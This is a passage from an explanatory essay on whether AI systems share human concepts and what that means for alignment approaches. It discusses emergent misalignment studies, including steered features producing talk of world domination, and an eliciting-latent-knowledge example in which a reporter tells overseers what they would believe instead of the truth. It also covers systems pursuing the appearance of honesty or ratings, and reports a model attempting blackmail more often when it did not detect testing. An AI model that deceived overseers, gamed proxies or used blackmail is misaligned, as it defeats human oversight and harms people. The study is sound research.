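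Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight questions researchers usually ask. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Yet across all the models, scores on those questions correlated at 0.84 with the average shift. Bad behaviours tend to increase together but can change separately, which fits a group of related concepts better than a single concept controlling them all.

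### Whether the concept is a human one

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigated where these concepts come from. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, and identified features that controlled the effect. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training, made 62% of its answers misaligned. Different features could produce different kinds of misalignment. In the smaller Gemma 2 9B, one led to declarations of world domination, another to rigid rules about gender, and a third to calls for mass mobilisation.

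The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. They found many stories about villains, domination and characters who set out to cause harm. This suggests that the models learned what bad behaviour is like partly from human stories, although the documents were a substitute for the models' training data, which the developers have not published.

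This could explain why training a model on insecure code also affects what it says about violence. Villains in stories often lie, insult people and want to rule the world, whereas real people who write insecure code are usually just careless. A model that learned about wrongdoing from fiction might associate these traits more closely than real life warrants. However, fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not reliably make the models misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same material did. The format or the artificial wording must therefore also have contributed.

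The concept is therefore probably human in origin, but it may not have the same boundaries as ours. Emergent misalignment also provides little evidence of convergence, because most comparisons are between copies of one network with different fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three fine-tuned versions of a small model had three of their five most important attention heads in the same places (attention heads are components that combine information from different words). All three started as the same network, so we would expect them to have much in common. Even when researchers compare different models, all of them learned from human writing.

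A test of whether a model shares our concept of wrongdoing would need cases that separate wrongdoing from things that often accompany it, such as violence and malice. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to save their life does something violent but not wrong. A charming salesman who sells a product he knows to be dangerous does wrong without any obvious malice. Researchers could check whether the features that control emergent misalignment respond more strongly to the salesman than to the surgeon. They could also compare how much the model's judgements differ from people's with how much people disagree with each other.

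To test whether other minds would form the concept, researchers need learners that have never encountered human morality. They could train agents from scratch in a simulated world where the agents have to trade and cooperate, then look for a representation that links cheating, stealing and injuring others. If agents with different designs and goals all formed this representation, that would support the view that the concept comes from social life in general. If only agents with human-like needs and relationships formed it, the commenter who traced "good" to social primates would probably be right.

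## Whether alignment needs convergent concepts

One commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* suspected that even knowing exactly which concepts are convergent would help little with alignment. The commenter doubted that linguistically validated concepts would help anyone interpret deep neural networks, and suggested building a different kind of AI system instead.

The commenter recommended treating the meanings that come from vision separately from those involved in symbolic reasoning. A visual learner might begin with edges, three-dimensional space and the motion of solid objects, then move on to shadows, leaves, trees and animals. It could also study people as a biologist studies other species. Wentworth and Lorell's teacups belong to this kind of learning. A symbolic learner works with words and other symbols, and its concepts mostly concern what people say, believe and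 want. The commenter did not consider visual learners a threat to humanity, but thought that an AI scientist could be a threat and would need symbolic reasoning. On this view, a theory of concepts like teacups would apply mainly to the less dangerous systems.

### A transparent reasoner taught in stages

The commenter's alternative would learn only from words and symbols, need little data, and store what it learned in a form its programmer could read. An early milestone would be understanding reported speech. For example, when Father Wolf says in *The Jungle Book* that it is time to hunt, the system should attribute the statement to the wolf, not the narrator. Other milestones include understanding truth, negation, class membership, believing and wanting. The system could then reason about its programmer's goals, and the programmer could study how well it did so before deciding whether to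 teach it geometry, physics or biology.

This way, researchers would not have to search for concepts in a network that nobody designed to be readable. They could also discover mistakes while the system was still weak. If it misunderstood "want", for example, they could correct it much more easily before it had learned physics than afterwards.

But the plan assumes that each lesson produces the intended concept. Suppose the programmer teaches "want" with stories in which characters say what they want. The system might instead form the concept "says that they want", which gives the same answers until a character lies about what they want. The programmer would still need to test for near misses like this, although a readable system would make the error easier to find.

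The plan also assumes that symbols are enough. If the programmer wants clean drinking water, the system might work out that they want something called "clean water" but be unable to recognise it. Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of connecting words to the things they stand for the *symbol grounding problem*. Another commenter on the 2024 proposal was astonished by how much language models learn from text alone, and compared this to drawing a map. From enough rough measurements of the distances between cities, a computer can reconstruct a nearly accurate map without knowing where any city is. However, rotating or mirroring the map leaves every distance the same, so someone still has to supply the locations of a few cities.

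The plan relies on shared word meanings more than it first appears to. Several of the concepts the programmer would teach, including "want" and "not", are semantic primes. Someone who doubts that such concepts will help us read an existing network can still use them to teach a new one, but would then have a separate reason to care whether a very different learner would pick up these concepts.

### Whether anyone has built one

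According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), researchers have tried to build general intelligence from symbolic reasoning since the 1950s, often on the theory that minds exist mainly to manipulate symbols. *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that neural networks without symbolic parts, once fully trained for translation, programming or mathematics, substantially outperformed the existing symbolic and hybrid systems, even though language had once seemed an ideal subject for the symbolic approach.

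This approach is difficult partly because a system needs so much ordinary knowledge. A commenter on *Goal*, a forum post about understanding intelligence, argued that it is impractical for programmers to write in facts such as the colour of tyres. But if the system learns them from unlabelled data, the commenter said, it will end up with a giant collection of numbered entities linked by probabilities, and nobody will know what the numbers stand for. Teaching in stages might help, because the programmer would know which lesson introduced which entity. This would become less informative as the system combined old concepts into new ones that no lesson had covered.

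Nobody seems to have built a system that fits the whole description. The commenter mentioned having investigated symbolic reasoning some years earlier but described no results. Other researchers have built or designed systems that resemble parts of it:

- *A cognitive neural architecture able to learn and communicate through natural language* (2015) describes a system that a person taught through conversation. It played the part of a girl, and learned to count, to compare ages, and that Letizia was its friend. When the teacher asked whether its friend was younger, it answered that she was older. The system was a neural network, so the programmer could not simply read what it had learned.
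- *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) proposes a simulated world in which a teacher guides a learner through language. The learner would start by finding objects and eventually complete missions such as trading two apples for a banana. The roadmap accepts that the learner's internal procedures might look nothing like a computer program, which gives up the transparency that the commenter wanted.
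- *Amanuensis* (2018) outlines four stages for training a programmer's assistant. In the third, the assistant learns to classify intentions and to confirm that it has understood an instruction. It begins with a statistical language model, so it isn't purely symbolic either.

Researchers now often combine neural and symbolic approaches. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) recommends this partly because people could then align a system by sharing knowledge with it in symbolic form. This works as intended only if the neural part applies each symbol to the same things people do, so the problem of matching concepts remains, though it is smaller.

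The transparent reasoner is therefore a distant prospect, but there are other, better reasons to think that alignment could succeed without convergent concepts.

### Human data may be enough

Alignment may not depend on every capable mind having the same concepts. Most AI systems that people want to align learn from human text and pictures, and if this gives them human concepts, it doesn't matter whether an alien would share them. For example, an engineer who wants a language model to avoid harming people needs the model and its users to share the concept "harm", and the model can learn it from what millions of people have written.

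The best reply is that future systems may learn differently. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess without studying any human games. Developers can also take a language model and train it further on tasks that a computer scores. The model then gets its first concepts from human text, but the later training rewards whatever raises the score. *Foom & Doom 2* predicts a change in AI much larger than the one that produced today's language models, leading to systems that learn more like brains do. If those systems relied less on human writing, people could no longer count on it to supply shared concepts.

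This reply is only as strong as the prediction it relies on, and a brain-like system might even be easier to understand. If Steven Byrnes is right that people's concepts match because their brains learn in almost the same way, a machine with a similar learning algorithm and similar experiences could share our concepts even if other kinds of minds might not.

### Teaching concepts deliberately

Developers could also choose which concepts a system should have and teach it those concepts. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that this has to come before any attempt to align values. Young children often think that a tall, thin glass contains more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both, so a child and an adult could agree that everyone should get an equal amount of juice and still disagree about which glasses hold equal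 amounts.

AI systems have made more serious mistakes of this kind. Rane and colleagues describe a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian because it had no concept of people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and an image classifier that had learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf". Better values would not have prevented either mistake.

Their goal is for people to be able to talk to AI systems as effectively as they talk to each other. This does not require identical concepts. One person may imagine a sweet red apple and another a sour green one, and they will still understand each other's shopping lists. Their approach has several parts:

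1. **Find out what people expect of one another.** Suppose, for example, that most children recognise apples by 18 months, know what it is like to hold and bite one by three years, and use the word reliably by five. Researchers could then test an AI system on each of these abilities, and on how typical it considers different kinds of apple.
2. **Connect words to the senses.** A robotics model called PaLM-E started with a language model and added what a robot perceived. It did very well on robot tasks, and its performance on tasks involving pictures and text also seemed to benefit.
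3. **Correct misunderstandings in conversation.** A person who was thinking of a red apple can easily switch to a green one when someone explains which they meant. AI systems should be able to do the same.

Rane and colleagues hope that measures of how people coordinate could show whether this is working. One such measure, *complexity matching*, estimates how much information passes between two interacting systems from the way each one's behaviour varies over time. It rises when people have a friendly conversation and falls when they argue. But it may reflect how well people get on more than whether they share concepts, since two people who argue about whether a tax is fair may understand each other perfectly.

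The main difficulty with deliberate teaching is that the learner has to generalise from the lessons. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with another of Quine's examples. A linguist sees someone point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit that is still attached" or "a moment in the life of a rabbit". All three meanings fit everything the linguist sees.

As with children's first words, the number of examples needed to teach a concept depends on how likely the learner already was to consider it. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no examples could be enough for a concept with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. A concept with a prior probability of 1 in 2^10,000 would need at least 10,000 examples, and more if any were ambiguous. Convergence therefore means that teaching takes fewer examples and is less likely to go wrong, but developers with plenty of data could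 also teach some contingent concepts.

### Starting from a mismatch

Some researchers plan for the possibility that an AI system's concepts do not match ours. The best-known example is work on *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem that the non-profit Alignment Research Center described in a 2021 report. The aim is to get a system to report its knowledge to us, even if it represents that knowledge in a very unfamiliar way.

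The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people train a second network, the *reporter*, to use the first system's internal activity to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. An honest reporter would translate the system's own information about the vault into an answer. Another reporter could work out what a person watching the camera would believe and give that as its answer.

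| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Imitating reporter: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can give correct training answers for the first two cases. In the third, they believe the camera, so they would mark the honest answer as wrong. If they leave such cases out, both reporters score perfectly in training, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The imitating reporter might be easier to learn if the system's concepts are very different from ours.

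The researchers looked for a training method that would produce the honest reporter in the worst case, where the system's internal model need not resemble a person's. They found ways each of their proposals could fail. Their work shows that researchers can study alignment without assuming convergence, but that the problem is hard without that assumption. If "diamond" were a convergent concept, the system would probably contain a fairly simple quantity for it, and the honest reporter would need to do less translation.

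Even this approach needs the system and its users to have something in common. The system's knowledge has to determine whether the diamond is there, or no reporter could answer correctly. This requirement is weaker than sharing a concept and, like the theorem about natural latents, ensures only that a correct translation exists. Researchers would still have to find that translation and tell it apart from a good imitation.

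### Training and checking behaviour

The most practical objection is that people already judge systems by what they do. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank a system's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the system to get high scores from that model. Nobody has to know which concepts the system uses. Employers similarly use references and past work to decide whether to trust a new accountant.

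However, employers can make this inference partly because accountants are human. An accountant who has handled small accounts honestly probably has the usual concept of theft and will apply it to large accounts too. An AI system that behaved just as well could be using a concept that differs from ours in cases nobody has tested. The wolf classifier would have passed any test in which all the wolves stood in snow. Rane and colleagues similarly argue that human feedback acts on a system's behaviour and may or may not encourage it to form human-like concepts.

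LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, explains the gap in terms of the *objective function*, the formula that training tries to optimise. Designers who want a system to label pictures correctly cannot optimise for that directly, so they use a formula that measures how far the system's guesses are from a set of known labels. The formula is only a proxy for what the designers want, but training has nothing else to optimise.

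More testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a system passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.03% of the time. A system that made a million decisions a day could still fail 300 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same in both. The second assumption is not always safe, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail more often once researchers had removed the directions for "fake" and similar words.

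It may be enough to train a system's behaviour if the system can do only limited harm and people can easily see and correct its mistakes. Knowing what concepts a system has becomes more important the more damage a single unexpected decision could do.

### Redirecting a system's search

The alignment plan that depends most on convergence is to find a concept that the system already has and make it the system's goal. *Natural Abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, describes this as one use for a theory of concepts. It would work roughly as follows:

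1. Find the part of the system that searches for plans.
2. Find what that part consults to score each plan.
3. Find the system's own representation of what its users value.
4. Replace the original scoring with that representation.

Suppose a cleaning robot chooses plans that make its dirt sensor give a low reading. It could do this by covering the sensor. If the robot also has a concept of what the residents would call a clean house, perhaps because it has to predict their complaints, its developers could have it choose plans using that concept instead. They would then not have to define a clean house in code, which would be almost impossible.

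The plan saves a lot of work, but only if the robot already has the concept and its developers can find it. If the closest thing in the robot is a concept of houses that look clean in photographs, the search will aim for that instead. The survey entry estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work in this area, which means few people are trying to find out whether such concepts exist in a usable form.

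The plan also assumes that the search is separate from the goal. A system could instead contain thousands of habits and partial plans, with no single place where it compares outcomes. Even if the search is separate, the highest-scoring plan could exploit a small difference between the system's concept and ours, as with image networks' concept of an apple.

The unsigned page *Convergence of abstractions* supports a version of this plan but calls it "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence. It suggests that pointing a system at a representation of human values could be an important stage in a longer process during which researchers correct their work. This use of the idea is more reasonable because a slightly wrong concept does less damage if people can still change it.

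Reading a system's plans requires less precision, because a person can check an unclear step before allowing the system to act. Researchers can already read some of a language model's intermediate steps without any theory of convergence. Convergence would give some assurance that they will also be able to read the steps of systems that learned from other data, and that they will be able to translate the most important steps.

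### Concepts that stay put

An alignment method might work on today's systems but fail later because a system's concepts change as it learns more. The concept of a planet changed in this way. The word comes from the Greek for "wanderer", because planets appeared to move against the stars. The Sun and the Moon did too, so they counted as planets, while the Earth did not. Later astronomers reclassified all three. An ancient astronomer given the goal of protecting every planet would have protected different objects after learning more.

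A person can often see what the original instruction was for and adjust it accordingly, but a machine whose goal refers to one of its own internal quantities might not. That quantity could lose its meaning when the machine adopts a better theory, or come to represent something its designers never considered.

If learners of very different ability converge on a concept, a single learner should also keep it as it improves. This may be the most valuable thing convergence could offer, because neither human training data nor past behaviour gives similar assurance about a system that knows much more than we do. The study in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero relied on the opposite kind of case, in which a stronger version of the program had concepts that a weaker one lacked.

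The theory of natural latents supports this hope only in part. Its guarantee covers a system that reorganises its knowledge without changing its predictions, but a system that becomes more capable makes different predictions. In the case of "planet", the discoveries changed astronomers' predictions as well as their categories. Temperature is a better candidate for a stable concept, because molecular theory explained it without changing which of two cups of tea counts as hotter.

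### Whether alignment needs language

LaCroix argues that *robust* value alignment requires linguistic communication. In an earlier version, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), alignment comes in degrees and is robust if two parties' values are close enough for the matter at hand. A music recommender can misjudge its user's tastes without much harm. As the stakes increase, the values have to match more closely, so the most powerful systems need the closest match.

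LaCroix gives several reasons for the claim:

- **People align their values with the help of language.** Parents raise children who may want different things and whom they cannot fully control. They pass on norms largely by talking to them, so children show that alignment between capable minds is possible.
- **Language can be very specific.** Simple signals are enough to coordinate simple goals. Because people can combine words in new ways, they can describe a complicated goal as precisely as they like, including one that concerns distant places or times.
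- **Differences in information cause misalignment.** A client who hires a lawyer cannot see everything the lawyer knows or does, which makes it hard to agree on the lawyer's instructions and enforce them. People who delegate work to an AI system are in a similar position, and communication reduces the difference.
- **Rigid rules have failed before.** LaCroix compares objective functions to the fixed symbols and rules of early AI. Both are too inflexible to capture what people want.

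These are good reasons to think that language helps a great deal, but they do not establish that it is necessary. Humans have always had language, so we cannot learn from their history what a different method would achieve. If researchers could read a person's preferences directly from brain activity and give them to a machine, the machine might be well aligned with that person without the two communicating in language. LaCroix allows for this by also defending the weaker claim that linguistic communication is highly valuable.

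Language does not guarantee shared concepts either, as "gavagai" shows. Understanding an instruction also takes more than knowing the literal meaning of its words. A commenter on the 2024 proposal gave the example "you left the door open", which usually means "close it". Wentworth and Lorell deliberately left such implications out of their models. Anyone who wants to direct an AI system by talking to it will need to account for them, because people leave much of what they want unsaid.

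Some researchers doubt that language models understand even the literal meaning. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* conjectures that these models have memorised very abstract rules about how symbols behave instead of learning a model of the world. In the experiment where researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude gave a different number of legs. That result counts against the simplest version of this view, but it does not show that Claude could recognise a spider, and a defender of the view could describe the replacement as swapping one symbol for another.

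If the argument from language is right, alignment requires people and an AI system to understand each other's words. That is demanding, but it applies only to one system and its users. The argument gives no reason to require that aliens, or AI systems trained without human data, share those meanings.

### Having a concept without pursuing it

Even if every capable mind formed our concept of harm, an AI system could use that concept to cause harm more effectively. A chess program, for example, represents the safety of both kings and probably uses much the same concept for each. It tries to protect one king and attack the other, and the concept of king safety doesn't determine which one it protects.

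Learning where the boundaries of "right" lie would not make a system want to stay inside them, even though part of understanding the word is knowing that one ought to do what is right. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* examines the hope that a system which understood the word would acquire the norm. It rejects defining "right" as whatever would cause a model of a person to agree that the word applies. One problem with that definition is that a skilful deceiver can get people to agree to terrible things. The page allows that a system with a complete predictive model of a person might learn the boundaries from examples and by asking about ambiguous cases. A commenter on the page found its arguments weak and thought they didn't properly allow for uncertainty about what it would take in practice to train a system out of its errors in understanding language.

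Training has to connect the system's behaviour to the right concept, and several concepts may fit the same training data. If people reward a system for answers they consider honest, it could come to pursue honesty, the appearance of honesty, or high ratings. A capable system probably has all three concepts, and pursuing any of them leads to the same answer whenever the person giving the rating is well informed. Convergence makes it more likely that the system has the concept of honesty, but training could still lead it to pursue one of the other two.

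Wentworth's early estimates were 70% for a simple representation of human values and 10% for his whole route to an aligned AI. If the route requires that representation, these figures imply that it would succeed only about one time in seven even with the representation in place.

### What each approach needs

The approaches differ mainly in how far a system and its users must share concepts, and in whether people would notice if they didn't. Developers can combine several approaches, but the table gives the requirements for each one on its own.

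| Approach | What must be shared | Between whom | What happens if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a system's search | A precise concept of what users value, already present in the system and easy to find | The system and its users, including after the system improves | The system pursues something close to the intended goal, and a strong search exploits the difference |
| Reading a system's plans | Enough concepts to follow every important step | The system and the people who inspect it | People miss or misread a step, perhaps the decisive one |
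| Relying on human training data | The concepts that people express in text and pictures | The system and the people who produced the data | The system does well on familiar cases and badly on unusual ones, or loses the concepts in later training |
| Teaching concepts deliberately | A similar way of generalising from examples | The system and its teachers | Teaching takes many more examples, and the system may learn "snow" instead of "wolf" |
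| Eliciting latent knowledge | Knowledge that determines the answers to people's questions, though not the concepts themselves | The system and the people who question it | No correct translation exists, or training produces a good imitation of one |
| Training and testing behaviour | Agreement about what to do in the cases that arise | The system and the people who judge it | Nobody notices until a case arises that the tests did not cover |
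| Giving instructions in natural language | The meanings of words, and what speakers leave unsaid | The system and the people who instruct it | The system follows the words but not the intention |
| A transparent symbolic reasoner | A few starting concepts, such as "say" and "want", and a readable way of storing later ones | The system and its programmer | The system misunderstands its programmer's goals, though the programmer may be able to see why |
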